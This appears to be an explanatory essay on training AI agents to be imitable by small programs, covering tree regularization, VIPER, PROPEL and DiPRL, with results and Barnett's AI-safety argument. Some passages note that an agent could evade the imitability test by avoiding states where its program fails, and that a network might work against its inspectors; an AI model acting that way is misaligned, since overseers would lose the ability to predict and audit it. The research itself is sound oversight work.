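# Should training reward AI agents for being easy for simple programs to imitate?

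## The proposal and its basic terms

Rewarding an AI agent for imitability means training it both to do its task well and to make choices that a short program can closely reproduce. The program might be a list of three rules or a small decision tree, which is a chart of yes-or-no questions with an action at the end of each branch. People can read a program that small, and if it matches the agent well, they can use it to predict what the agent will do. The agent itself remains a large neural network and ideally keeps most of a large network's skill.

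### Agents and how they train

*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) defines the standard terms of reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. At each step the agent is in a state, described by a list of features such as the position and speed of a cart. It chooses an action, arrives in a new state and receives a reward, a number that rates the outcome. The return is the sum of the rewards over time. The policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy gives one action for each state, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability. Training adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, which is an average because most environments involve chance. For complicated tasks the policy is usually a neural network, a formula with many adjustable numbers called weights, and a person can learn almost nothing about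 what the agent will do by reading them.

Training adjusts a model to raise a quantity called the training objective. Developers often add a term called a regularizer to this objective, to favour some solutions over others that do the task about as well. One common regularizer penalizes large weights. The blog post *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* describes regularization as a way to tell the learning procedure which region of the space of possible models its designers prefer. Designers usually regularize to improve performance on new data, but they can have other aims, and the post considers favouring models that people can understand.

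Distillation trains one model, the student, to reproduce the outputs of another, the teacher. The teacher labels many states with the actions it would take, and the student learns from the labels. If the student is a small decision tree, a person can read it.

Comparing a student with a teacher requires a measure of how far apart they are. For stochastic policies the usual choice is the KL divergence, short for Kullback–Leibler. If the agent takes action a with probability P(a) and the program takes it with probability Q(a), then

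KL(P‖Q) = sum over all actions a of P(a) · log( P(a) / Q(a) )

The divergence is zero when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and it grows when Q gives little probability to actions that P takes often. If the agent turns left 90% of the time and right 10%, while the program turns each way half the time, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). The order matters, since swapping the two roles gives about 0.51.

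Developers already train language models with a penalty of this kind, rewarding good responses and penalizing drift from a fixed reference model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that the penalty applies when the model raises the probability of responses that are unlikely under the reference model. The reference is itself a large language model, so staying close to it doesn't make the trained model easier to understand. The imitability proposal replaces the reference with a small program that can change to fit the agent.

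### The formula

Under the proposal, training looks for the policy π with the highest score:

score(π) = J(π) − λ · Δ(π)

Δ(π) = the minimum, over programs g in G, of the average, over states s in T, of d(π(s), g(s))

J(π) is the policy's expected return on its task. G is the set of programs that count as simple enough, and g is one of them. T is the set of tested states, and s is one of them. π(s) is the agent's output in state s, g(s) is the program's output in the same state, and d is the distance between the two outputs, which is zero when they agree and grows the more they differ. Averaging d over T gives the agent's distance from one particular program. Δ(π) is the smallest such average for any program in G, which makes it the agent's distance from its best available imitator. An agent with a low Δ has high imitability. The developer sets λ (lambda), a number that is zero or above.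 Lowering Δ(π) by one makes up for losing λ points of return, and at λ = 0 the formula is ordinary reinforcement learning.

G needs a size limit because a neural network is itself a program. Without the limit, G would contain an exact copy of every agent, and Δ would always be zero.

Lee, Jin and colleagues (2019) published the closest formula to this one in *Functional Transparency for Structured Data*, but for models that make predictions rather than agents that act. They train an unrestricted predictor together with a "witness" from a simple family, such as linear functions or decision trees, and minimize the prediction error plus λ times the predictor's deviation from the best witness. For agents, Galashov, Jayakumar and colleagues (2019), in *Information asymmetry in KL-regularized RL*, maximize expected return minus a constant times the KL divergence from a "default policy", which learns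 alongside the agent. They limit the default policy by hiding information from it. For example, if a body must walk to a target, the default policy might receive information about the body's joints but not the target. They note that without such a restriction, the default policy would become a copy of the agent. A program class with no size limit has the same problem. They aimed to speed up learning, and their default policy is a neural network that isn't meant for people to read.

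In both cases, training can alternate between two steps. The first step fits the imitator to the current agent, which is distillation. The second trains the agent on its objective, including the penalty, while the imitator stays fixed. The two steps repeat until further rounds change little.

Suppose, for example, that G holds every program of up to three rules. Policy A earns a return of 10 and matches one of these programs in every tested state, so its Δ is 0 and its score is 10 whatever λ is. Policy B earns a return of 11, but its best imitator in G differs from it in 20% of the tested states, at distance 1 each time. Its Δ is therefore 0.2 × 1 = 0.2, and its score is 11 − 0.2λ, which is higher than A's only when λ is below 5. At λ = 2, B scores 10.6 and training favors it. At λ = 8, B scores 9.4 and training favors A.

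The penalty is the same whether B finds a clever shortcut or does something its developers would forbid in the 20% of states where it differs from the program. The formula also compares only outputs, so a policy can reach a distance of zero without its inner workings becoming any simpler.

### What the formula leaves open

Four choices remain before anyone can train with this objective, and each of them can reverse the result of the example.

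If the program class G allowed five rules instead of three, and two more rules were enough to cover B's exceptions, B would have a distance of zero and would win at every λ. In practice, the limit tends to depend on what people can read. *Scheduling That Speaks* (2026), which trains programs to do scheduling, caps their depth at four because large programs are hard for humans to understand. The language of the programs matters as much as their size. "Turn left if x is greater than y" is one short rule, but a decision tree that can only compare one feature at a time with a fixed threshold needs many comparisons to approximate it.

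The simplest measure of distance between the agent and the program scores each state 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. The average distance is then the share of states in which they disagree, and fidelity is the share in which they agree, which is 80% for B. KL divergence is finer because it registers differences in probability, but it becomes infinite if the program gives zero probability to an action that the agent sometimes takes. A decision tree that outputs a single action per state often does this, so its designers have to give the other actions some probability or choose another measure.

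A worse flaw in counting disagreements is that it can rank a useless imitator above a good one. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) prove this in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction* by constructing an environment with a good reference policy and two imitators, one that always goes left and one that always goes right. The imitator that goes left disagrees with the reference in a share of states that shrinks towards zero as the episode gets longer, yet it earns nothing because it errs at a choice that determines the whole reward. The other disagrees in a fixed share of states but earns almost the full reward. They propose weighting each state by the gap in future reward between the reference policy's action and the worst available action.

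The third choice is which states to test. If T missed the 20% of states where B departs from its program, B would look perfectly imitable. T can also be too small. A decision tree of depth k has at most 2^k endpoints, and Lee and colleagues prove that the tested region needs at least 2^k + 1 points, or 17 for depth four, before the penalty can have any guaranteed effect. With fewer points, some tree will match the model's outputs whatever they are. Lee and colleagues also choose a separate witness for each small neighbourhood of inputs, which is a much weaker requirement than the formula above, where one program has to fit everywhere. A predictor can look linear in every neighbourhood they test and still be far from linear overall.

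An agent's policy partly determines which states it encounters. If T consists of the states the agent visits during training, the agent can therefore lower its penalty by avoiding situations in which the program fails. This might be welcome caution, or it might be a way to evade the test.

Last, someone has to decide whether to deploy the agent or the program. A commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* asks why anyone would use a neural network if the decision tree is interpretable. The reply is that the network should perform better. Deploying the network, though, makes the program only an imperfect description of the agent, and another commenter asks what happens if something goes wrong in a case where the two disagree. The post's author had no good answer on hand. Deploying the program avoids this problem but loses performance. It also changes the objective, which should then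 measure the program's own return, because the agent is only a means of finding the program.

### Two alternatives

Saulières, who reviews more than 250 papers, divides work on interpretable policies into 54 works that learn an interpretable policy directly and 34 that fit an interpretable surrogate to an opaque policy. Rewarding agents for being easy to imitate is a third approach.

In *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization*, Marton, Grams and colleagues (2024) train a small decision tree from the start. The main advantage is that people can read the same tree that the agent runs. Training is unstable, however, because changing one question near the top of the tree can send most states down different branches. The agent also can never be better than the best tree of the permitted size.

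The other route trains a neural network only to maximize return, then uses distillation to extract a program from it. Bastani and colleagues take this route, drawing on the idea that networks often beat simpler models because they are easier to train, not because they can represent better behaviour. If so, there may be a good small program that direct training would fail to find but that a network can help locate. In *Optimizing for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks with Tree Regularization*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2021) object that extraction from a finished network is "somewhat ill-posed". Ordinary training does nothing to keep a network simple, so the extracted program has to oversimplify it. Marton and colleagues similarly object that the policy people inspect is not the one that training optimized.

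An imitability reward acts earlier, while the network is still learning. Wu and colleagues make the case for it in arguing for their own method, which penalizes networks that only a large decision tree can match. Neural networks commonly have many solutions of similar accuracy, and if some are much simpler than others, a penalty can select a simple one with little loss of accuracy. In the example, this requires a policy that earns close to 11 and still follows three rules nearly everywhere. Wu and colleagues concede that many domains may have no such solution, in which case a strong penalty just makes the model worse.

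### Simulatability, and why people want it

All three routes produce a program that a person can run by hand. The usual definition of this property comes from Lipton's *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016), which calls a model simulatable if a person can take the input and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". Lipton separates the size of the model from the work needed for one prediction. A decision tree of depth ten can have 1,024 endpoints, far too many to hold in mind, yet any single decision takes ten questions. What counts as reasonable time is subjective, though human limits keep the range fairly narrow. A model's type alone therefore doesn't make it simulatable, and Lipton argues that a deep decision tree can be less transparent than a compact neural network.

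Taken strictly, the definition seems to exclude any system that outperforms people, since a person who could run it by hand would perform as well as it does. *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* therefore proposes a looser standard, under which someone who has studied the algorithm for a few hours must be able to run it with pen and blank paper, given enough time. A commenter doubts that the strict version excludes so much, because training might discover a very simple rule that nobody had thought of.

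More recent work has moved from running the model to predicting it. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) uses "simulatability" to mean the degree to which an explanation helps a simulator, which can be another language model, predict a model's outputs. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning that a language model writes before it answers.

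One use of a simulatable model is auditing. Wu and colleagues envision doctors changing an input to see how the output changes, checking each step against medical knowledge, and looking for bias in the data. A second use is formal verification, which means proving that a system never does some particular thing. A decision tree divides the space of states into regions and takes one action in each. If the environment's physics is also simple enough, a question such as whether the ball can ever get past the paddle becomes a set of linear inequalities, and standard software can either show that they have no solution or produce a counterexample. Bastani and colleagues chose trees for this reason, since the same proofs are very slow or infeasible for neural networks. A third use is prediction, because someone who knows the rules can say in advance what the agent will do in a situation nobody has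 tried. If the agent is run instead of the program, these benefits hold only where the agent and program match, so a proof about B's three-rule program establishes nothing about B in the 20% of states where they differ.

### Properties that imitability resembles

Imitability, compressibility, distillability and legibility are different properties, and an agent can have one without the others. An agent is compressible if it has a short description of any kind. A policy that picks its actions with a pseudorandom number generator can be written in a few lines of code, but no small decision tree will match it. A short description may also be too hard to find, so a commenter on *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* prefers a measure that penalizes a program's running time as well as its length. Distillability depends on the student as well as the teacher. A second neural network may easily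 copy an agent that no three-rule program can. Legibility concerns what a weaker reader can follow. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* applies the word to written reasoning that weaker models can understand, which may let a reader check one answer without helping them predict the next. In robotics, legibility has another meaning. Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, call a motion legible if it reveals the robot's goal, and find that legibility and predictability often conflict. *A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) gives separate formulas for legibility, the probability that an observer assigns to the robot's true goal, and predictability, how well the observer can foresee the rest of the motion. A robot arm that swings wide to show which of two cups it is reaching for scores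 well on legibility and badly on predictability.

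## Training networks to agree with small decision trees

Tree regularization is a training penalty that grows with the size of the decision tree needed to imitate a neural network. *Beyond Sparsity* (Wu, Hughes and colleagues, 2017) introduced it for networks that make predictions, mostly about patients. These networks don't act, but the experiments are still relevant to agents because they measured how much the penalty reduces accuracy and how closely the tree matches the network after training.

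Tree regularization lets the decision tree grow, within loose limits, until it matches the network well, and uses the tree's size as the penalty. The formula in the previous section instead limited the program's size and penalized any remaining disagreement.

### How the penalty works

Training lowers this quantity:

loss(W) = E(W) + λ · Ω(W)

W is the list of the network's weights, E(W) is its prediction error on the training data, and Ω(W) (omega) is the size of the tree. As before, λ sets the strength of the penalty.

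Computing Ω takes three steps. First, the network makes a yes-or-no prediction for every example in a reference set taken from the training data. A standard algorithm then fits a decision tree to those predictions, ignoring the true outcomes, and prunes branches whose removal improves the tree's predictions on separate data. Finally, the computer runs each example through the tree and counts the questions it passes through before it reaches an endpoint. Ω is the average of these counts, called the average path length.

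Wu and colleagues preferred average path length to the number of questions in the whole tree because a person simulating a prediction follows only one path. Suppose a tree reaches a prediction for 95% of patients after two questions and for the other 5% after twelve. The average is 0.95 × 2 + 0.05 × 12 = 2.5 questions, even though the branches for the unusual patients may make up most of the tree. A penalty on the total number of questions would be large for this tree, which may need those branches to be accurate.

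The choice is less attractive to anyone worried about rare misbehaviour, because elaborate exceptions add little to the penalty if they are rare, and very rare ones can add nothing. In the medical experiments, every endpoint had to cover at least 1,000 training examples, roughly 1% of the hourly records in the sepsis data, so a smaller exception couldn't get its own endpoint.

Gradient descent, the method by which networks learn, can't use the penalty as defined. It works out how the loss would respond to a slight change in each weight, then moves all the weights a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Fitting a tree involves discrete choices, so a slight change in a weight usually leaves the tree exactly as it was and occasionally alters it abruptly, and neither case provides a direction to follow.

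Wu and colleagues therefore train a second network, the surrogate, which takes all the first network's weights as input and estimates the average path length. This estimate varies smoothly with the weights, so it has a gradient, and training adds it to the loss in place of the true value.

The surrogate needs training examples that each pair a set of weights with the true path length of the matching tree. Each training step of the main network yields only one pair, which is very few for a function of thousands of weights. Wu and colleagues add pairs from random weights and from separate networks trained without the penalty. They also discard old pairs, because the main network's weights move away from the weights in those pairs. In the experiments on real datasets, they retrain the surrogate every 25 epochs (passes through the training data). The surrogate has a single layer of 25 units.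 When they tried 100 units, it predicted path lengths extremely well for a few iterations and then quickly got worse.

### Accuracy at equal path length

Wu and colleagues compared tree regularization with two common penalties, L1, which adds up the absolute values of the weights, and L2, which is based on their squares. They trained networks at many strengths of each penalty, fitted a tree to every network, and plotted accuracy against path length. They measured accuracy by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. They also compared the networks with decision trees trained directly on the data.

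The simplest task has 500 points in a square, labelled by whether they lie above a parabola, with some labels near the curve flipped to invite overfitting. Strong L1 and L2 penalties made the network's boundary nearly straight, so it classified the points badly. The tree penalty produced a boundary made of horizontal and vertical segments, the only kind a decision tree can produce. With average path lengths below five, these networks had higher AUC than the L1 and L2 networks. The true boundary is a smooth curve, so the penalty changed the network's behaviour to fit what a decision tree can represent.

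The other tasks use recurrent networks, which read a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. One dataset is synthetic, with 100 sequences of 50 steps, and half of its 14 features are noise. Wu and colleagues wrote the rule that generates the labels, so they could check the trees against it. Under a strong penalty, the tree shrank to three conditions consistent with the true rule. Tree-regularized networks reached an AUC near 0.9 with an average path length of 10, while networks with L1 or L2 regularization needed more than 25. Seven of ten runs from different random starting weights gave trees with the same structure.

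The first of three real datasets covers 11,786 intensive-care patients with sepsis, with 35 vital signs and laboratory results recorded each hour and five outcomes to predict, including death in hospital and the use of a ventilator. The second covers 53,236 people with HIV and 15 outcomes. The third consists of speech recordings from 630 people, in which the network has to detect consonants such as "b" and "g". For sepsis, tree regularization raised AUC by 0.05 to 0.1 at path lengths of 2 to 10. For speech, the gain was the same size at lengths of 20 to 30. For predicting a dangerously low immune-cell count in HIV patients, it was 0.03 to 0.15 at lengths of 10 to 15. For predicting whether HIV patients would take their drugs as directed, it was at most 0.05, and every method did poorly with short paths.

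The main sepsis comparison uses networks with 100 units. The appendix gives results for smaller networks and simpler models, some of which are surprisingly strong. The path lengths below are sums over five trees, one for each outcome.

| Model (sepsis data) | AUC, ventilator | AUC, death within 90 days | Summed path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 units, no tree penalty | 0.878 | 0.727 | 94.2 |
| 100 units, λ = 70 | 0.881 | 0.738 | 61.0 |
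| 100 units, λ = 2,000 | 0.834 | 0.717 | 48.2 |
| 100 units, λ = 5,000 | 0.675 | 0.655 | 26.1 |
| 5 units, no tree penalty | 0.880 | 0.730 | 45.4 |
| Decision tree trained directly | 0.851 | 0.702 | 76.2 |
| Logistic regression | 0.824 | 0.699 | 32.5 |

With a moderate penalty (λ = 70), the trees were about a third shorter and the network was slightly more accurate than without the penalty, which supports the hope that a simple solution sometimes exists among many good ones. At λ = 2,000, though, the large network did worse on both outcomes than a network with only five units and no tree penalty, which also had slightly shorter trees. At λ = 5,000, the large network did much worse than logistic regression, which adds up weighted features. For sepsis, then, choosing a smaller network would have achieved much of what the penalty did.

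On the HIV dataset, however, the penalty worked better than shrinking the network. A five-unit network without the penalty predicted mortality with an AUC of 0.681 and a summed path length of 58.3, while a 100-unit network with the penalty at λ = 300 had an AUC of 0.818 and a summed path length of 54.1.

Wu and colleagues also tried adding a tree-regularized network to a hidden Markov model, a simpler model that sorts each time step into one of a fixed number of states. The combined model reached an AUC of 0.88 on ventilator use with an average path length of 28, compared with 60 for the network alone. But the tree imitates only the network's contribution, so a person simulating the full prediction would also have to work through the Markov model.

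The tree penalty added little computing time. On the speech data, an epoch took 2,116 seconds with L2 and 3,977 with the tree penalty when the surrogate was retrained. Retraining happens only once every 25 epochs, so the average with the tree penalty was 2,191 seconds, about 4% more than with L2.

### Separate trees for separate regions

A single small tree may be a poor match for a network that has to handle very different cases. Doctors in intensive care, for instance, don't expect the same rules to apply to patients at low and high risk. With one tree for all patients, a penalty strong enough to keep the tree readable makes the network too crude. In *Regional Tree Regularization for Interpretability in Deep Neural Networks*, Wu, Parbhoo and colleagues (2019) divide the inputs into regions that experts recognize, such as levels of organ failure, and fit a separate tree in each.

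Penalizing the sum of the path lengths over all regions failed because training could lower the sum by reducing an easy region to a trivial rule while a difficult region stayed complicated. Penalizing only the region with the longest average path fixed this but made training about nine times longer. Wu and colleagues suspect that the penalty alternated between two regions, each growing more complicated while the other was penalized. Their final version divides the penalty among only the few most complicated regions.

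In a test with five rectangular regions, 250 noisy training points and 5,000 test points, an unpenalized network classified 83.0% of the test points correctly with an average path length of 17.9. A penalty based on one tree for the whole space cut the length to 6.3, with 84.5% correct. The final regional version classified 93.1% correctly with a length of 8.2. Regional penalties also did best on four public datasets and on new versions of the critical-care and HIV tasks. With a very strong penalty, the networks performed about as well as separate decision trees trained directly in each region.

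In the 2019 paper, Wu and colleagues were also less confident about the original method. The earlier experiments had produced stable trees under strong penalties, but they now reported that the surrogate was very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and that repeated runs often ended in different solutions. This was partly because the tree-fitting software made random choices, so the same network could receive different path lengths on different runs. Fixing the random seed cut the surrogate's average squared error from 0.116 to 0.024. In a separate comparison, adding artificial training pairs, made by blending recent sets of weights, cut it from 0.069 to 0.015. Without these extra pairs, the penalty had practically no effect on the network.

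### Later uses and the limits of scale

Wu and colleagues wrote in a longer 2021 paper, discussed in the previous section, that the method works for networks with hundreds of units, which they consider enough for many medical problems. The largest regularized network in the 2017 tables has 54,700 weights, while large language models have billions.

The surrogate is the main obstacle to using this method on larger networks. Wu and colleagues expected it to be much smaller than the network being trained, but it takes every weight of that network as an input and connects each one to 25 units. For 54,700 weights, that is about 1.4 million connections. A network with a billion weights would need a surrogate with 25 billion connections, and each example used to train the surrogate would require fitting a new tree.

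Others have had the same difficulty on smaller problems. *An Interpretable Power System Transient Stability Assessment Method with Expert Guiding Neural-Regression-Tree* (2024) applies tree regularization to predicting whether an electrical grid will stay stable after a disturbance. Its surrogate gets one new example per epoch. The paper warns that too few examples lead to overfitting and inaccurate path lengths, so it sets a base number of examples for training the surrogate. *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) concludes that the surrogate probably makes training slow and tuning cumbersome. It also describes an alternative by Schaaf and colleagues that needs no surrogate because it penalizes the weights directly, but notes that such methods are somewhat less accurate because the network can no longer form arbitrary decision boundaries.

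All of these networks are predictors. For agents, a more direct option is to train the tree as the policy. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) trains a "soft" tree with smooth branches by gradient descent, then converts it into an ordinary decision tree.

### What fidelity leaves out

The networks in the 2017 paper agreed with their trees on 81% to 93% of test examples. Agreement was lowest for death in hospital among sepsis patients and highest for three outcomes, two of them in the HIV data. Wu and colleagues summarize the range as about 85% to 90% and conclude that the tree is trustworthy in most cases. Agreement was similar for the regional version, between 87.6% and 91.0%.

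These figures describe single predictions, and an overseer often cares about a whole sequence. The sepsis records last 15 hours on average, with a prediction every hour. If the tree and the network agree 90% of the time at each step and the disagreements are independent, they agree at all 15 steps with probability

0.9¹⁵ ≈ 0.21

If the network and the tree agree on 81% of steps, the probability that they match on a whole sequence is about 4%. To match on 90% of whole sequences, they would have to agree on about 99.3% of steps.

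Disagreements between the tree and the network are unlikely to be independent, since a patient who is unusual at noon is probably still unusual at one o'clock. A per-step fidelity of 90% could mean that the disagreements all fall in a tenth of the patients and the tree matches the network perfectly for the rest, or that they are spread evenly and every patient's record contains one or two.

Agents pose a further problem because their actions change their next state, whereas a prediction about a patient doesn't change the next blood test. After the first disagreement, the agent and the program would be in different situations, so a fidelity score computed on states the agent visited wouldn't show what the program would do in the states it reached.

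High fidelity can also be easy to achieve. If a network predicts survival for 90% of patients, a "tree" that has no questions and always predicts survival agrees with it 90% of the time, but doesn't identify any of the patients the network predicts will die. And because the tree is fitted to yes-or-no predictions, the fitting algorithm doesn't distinguish a network that gives a patient a 51% chance of dying from one that gives 99%.

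The plots of AUC against path length have a related weakness, because they show the network's AUC but the tree's path length. A doctor working through the tree by hand follows a short path but may not get the network's accuracy.

Wu and colleagues also showed two of the sepsis trees to a clinician who specializes in the disease. He found the ventilator tree sensible, since its questions concerned oxygen, carbon dioxide and breathing rate. The tree for death in hospital was stranger, predicting high mortality for some young patients with no organ failure and low mortality for others who had it. This led to hypotheses about how variables missing from the data had affected training. Wu and colleagues note that simpler methods, which only measure how sensitive a prediction is to each input, wouldn't have allowed such reasoning.

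This is the kind of audit that simulatable models are supposed to make possible. But death in hospital is also the outcome with the lowest fidelity, 81%, measured on a somewhat smaller network than the one behind the clinician's tree. If the tree he read was about as faithful, its predictions differed from the network's roughly one time in five, and the odd branches may have been among the errors. Someone could easily check by running the network on those young patients and seeing whether it makes the same predictions.

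In 2019, another clinician compared two trees for high-risk HIV patients, one from a regionally regularized network and one trained directly on the same patients. He preferred the network's tree because its questions captured more genetic information about the virus, which helped him reason about drug resistance. One clinician's preference is weak evidence, but it suggests that a network can help find a good tree even if nobody deploys the network.

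### Barnett's case and the objections to it

Matthew Barnett's *One Way to Think About ML Transparency* (2019) makes the most explicit argument for applying this idea to AI safety. He presents regularization as a middle way between using only algorithms that people already understand, which aren't very powerful, and extracting readable pseudocode from a trained network, which he expects to be very hard in general.

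Barnett used tree regularization as his example and took its results as evidence that the approach is viable, since the networks did much better than decision trees trained on the same tasks. The sepsis table supports this only for moderate penalties. Barnett also called the near doubling of training time "a rather crucial flaw", but the added time almost disappears when the surrogate is retrained every 25 epochs. The size of the surrogate is a more serious problem.

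In the comments, Wei Dai asked whether 85% to 90% agreement is good enough for safety, and how to interpret the network in the remaining cases. Barnett replied that he wasn't endorsing tree regularization as a safety strategy and found it hard to see how it could help with alignment. He wanted, more broadly, for training to favour models that are easier to look inside, and he thought people might never need to extract the tree. Dai also asked about failures in cases where the tree and the network disagree, which Barnett couldn't answer at the time. Barnett later argued that such cases only limit how accurately people can inspect a network, unless the network is working against them. He then came to think that in some circumstances it would be.

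Barnett concedes a lot in the first reply, because if the tree isn't meant to describe the network, the case for the penalty rests on the claim that the penalty makes the network easier to understand by other means. The experiments on tree regularization don't test that claim, because path length and fidelity both depend only on the network's outputs.

Commenters in the thread also discussed why anyone should keep the network if the tree is interpretable. One suggested that with a good enough extraction procedure, the tree would be about as accurate as the network, and the method would amount to a neat way of training decision trees. Barnett, who wanted to keep the network for its performance, conceded that tree regularization doesn't combine that performance with an interpretation people can understand.

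It is hard for a network to agree closely with its tree and also be much more accurate. When two models give different answers to a yes-or-no question, exactly one of them is right. Suppose a network agrees with its tree on 90% of cases and is four percentage points more accurate. Then the network must be right and the tree wrong in 7% of cases, and the reverse must hold in 3%. The network's entire advantage comes from cases in which the tree wrongly predicts its answer. Wu and colleagues accept this in their 2019 paper, where they call perfect fidelity undesirable because a network should be free to depart from the tree on difficult examples. That is reasonable for a prediction tool whose errors doctors can catch, but an agent's overseers couldn't use the tree to predict its behavior in the cases that justify running the network.

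A third objection, from a commenter in the thread, was that for harder tasks such as image classification, any reasonably accurate tree will be large, with or without regularization. Barnett agreed that large trees are much less interpretable than small ones. In their 2017 paper, Wu and colleagues had left inputs such as pixels to future work, because a question about one pixel's brightness means little to a reader, even in a short tree.

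A commenter on *Transparency Trichotomy*, another post about ways to make AI systems understandable, argues more generally that path length in a decision tree is the wrong measure of whether people understand a system well enough to rule out bad behaviour. The commenter thinks that nobody knows the right measure, and that training a system to score well on a substitute will tend to raise the score without improving people's understanding.

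## Training policies to be programs or to stay close to them

Tree regularization produces a decision tree that usually matches a neural network's outputs, but the network still makes the decisions. Researchers who work on agents have mostly gone further and used a program to choose the actions. The agent and the program are then the same, so the problem becomes finding a program that performs well.

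Gradient descent can't search for a program directly, for the same reason it couldn't use the tree penalty as defined. Researchers get around this by extracting a program from a finished network, by alternating between a network and its nearest program during training, or by training a blend of many programs that narrows to a single one. In 2026, several groups also had language models write the programs.

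### Extracting a program from a finished network

VIPER is the extraction method for which Bastani and colleagues devised their weighting of states by how much a mistake would cost. It needs a network that already performs well and an estimate of the future reward of each action in each state. It then works as follows:

1. The network plays some episodes, and the computer records every state it visits and the action it takes there.
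2. The computer draws a sample from the records, favouring states where the worst action would lose the most reward.
3. A standard algorithm fits a decision tree to the sample.
4. The tree plays some episodes. The computer adds the states it reaches to the records, each with the action the network would have taken.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat, and the tree that does best in separate tests is the result.

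Step 4 is there because a tree that makes a mistake can reach states the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to copy.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the Atari game Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes (questions and endpoints together) to win every point, while the same procedure without the weighting needed 7,967. On cart-pole, where a moving cart has to keep a hinged pole upright, a tree with one question and two actions was enough for a perfect score. For the half-cheetah, a simulated running robot, the tree had 9,757 nodes and scored 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network.

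Programmatically interpretable reinforcement learning, a method from 2018, also starts from a trained network, but it searches for programs in a richer language than decision trees. It makes local changes to a program to find one that behaves more like the network. In TORCS, a car-racing simulator, its programs could drive more smoothly than networks and transferred more easily to environments not seen in training. However, Bastani and colleagues note that networks outperformed its programs even on cart-pole.

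### Why late extraction can go wrong

Suppose again that policy A earns 10 and follows a three-rule program exactly, while policy B earns 11 but departs from its nearest three-rule program in 20% of states. Ordinary training selects B. Extraction then searches for the program closest to B, which might earn only 3 if B's departures from it prevent serious failures. A's program would earn 10, but extraction isn't designed to find it, because it searches for programs that imitate B.

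This loss is called the distillation gap, and it can be large. In *DiPRL*, Hu, Zhang and Baier (2026) used VIPER to train decision trees to imitate their own networks. The trees matched the networks on cart-pole but not on harder tasks. In a lunar landing game, the networks averaged 283 points and the trees 164. In DoorKey, where an agent has to fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal, the networks averaged 0.97 and the trees 0.55.

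To narrow the gap, Verma, Le and colleagues, in *Imitation-Projected Policy Gradient for Programmatic Reinforcement Learning* (2019), bring the program into training. Their method, now better known as PROPEL, starts from a program g and repeats two steps:

Update: h(s) = g(s) + c · f(s), where training adjusts f to raise J(h) and leaves g fixed

Projection: new g = the program in G with the smallest distance from h

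The function f is a neural network that corrects the program, and the constant c scales the correction. Adding the correction to the program's output makes sense because the actions are numbers, such as the position of an accelerator pedal. The update step can use gradient descent because it changes only the network. The projection step then finds the program that best imitates the corrected policy, using a loop much like VIPER's. After the last round, only the program is kept.

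Each update starts from a program and moves a limited distance from it, so the nearest program is unlikely to be far away. If a correction raises the return but no program can reproduce it, the projection removes it and the next update starts from a program. Extracting a program only after the network has finished training leaves no later updates to recover what the extraction loses.

Verma and colleagues prove that errors in the projection step don't build up from round to round. They assume that a blend of two policies never earns less reward than the average of their separate rewards. Many control tasks violate this assumption. For example, a car can pass an obstacle on the left or the right, but averaging the two steering angles takes it into the obstacle. In practice, the method significantly outperformed earlier ways of learning programs in three continuous control domains, including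 TORCS.

### Reading a learned program

PROPEL found this program for the accelerator of a TORCS car, shown here in slightly simplified notation:

```
if -0.011 < TrackPos < 0.011
then PID(RPM, 0.45, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39)
else PID(RPM, 0.39, 3.54, 0.03, 53.39)
```

TrackPos is the car's position relative to the centre line. The edges of the track are at −1 and 1, so the condition on the first line holds only when the car is almost exactly in the middle.

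The second line applies in that case. PID stands for proportional–integral–derivative, a standard type of controller that compares a sensor reading with a target. Its output depends on the current gap between them, the gap accumulated over time and how fast the gap is changing. The last three numbers are their weights. The sensor, RPM, measures engine speed. Verma and colleagues don't explain the first number, 0.45, but it is presumably the target.

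The third line applies everywhere else and differs only in that first number, which drops to 0.39. So the program holds the engine at one speed in the middle of the track and at a slightly lower speed elsewhere.

The program uses two of the car's 29 sensors, so a reader can also see what it ignores. It has no input for the shape of the road ahead, which means the car can't slow down for a bend until the bend has affected its position or engine speed. But the three lines aren't enough to predict whether the car will get round a particular corner, because that also depends on the steering, the tyres and the track.

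### Hardening a soft program

Hu and colleagues do not use a separate network. Their programs are lists of rules of the form "if this condition holds, take this action; otherwise go to the next rule", with a maximum depth of six. Each condition compares a weighted sum of the state's features with zero.

To make such a program trainable, they soften it in two ways. They replace each yes-or-no condition with a number between 0 and 1, which is near 1 if the condition clearly holds and near one half if it is borderline. They also train programs of every permitted depth together and blend their outputs:

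π(a|s) = sum over depths d of p_d · π_d(a|s)

Here p_d is the weight of the program of depth d, and the weights add up to 1. Everything in the blend varies smoothly, so gradient descent can adjust it.

The blend is hard to read, so it must eventually be reduced to a single program. An earlier method, π-PRL, does this in one step partway through training, by keeping the depth with the largest weight, discarding the rest and making the conditions strict. If the discarded parts were useful, performance drops, and further training of the remaining program only sometimes reverses the drop.

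DiPRL, the method of Hu and colleagues, makes the blend harden gradually by penalizing its entropy, a measure of how evenly the weights are spread:

H = − sum over depths d of p_d · log(p_d)

With six equally weighted depths, H is log 6, or about 1.79. When one depth has all the weight, H is zero. The target is a tenth of the maximum, about 0.18, which corresponds to roughly 97% of the weight on one depth. The penalty grows stronger while H is above the target and weaker while H is below it, so training can try different depths early on but has to settle on one later.

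The penalty matters because hardening discards a share of the weight equal to 1 minus the largest p_d, and this share is never more than H. From this, Hu and colleagues derive a limit on the lost return:

loss ≤ Δ · H / (1 − γ)

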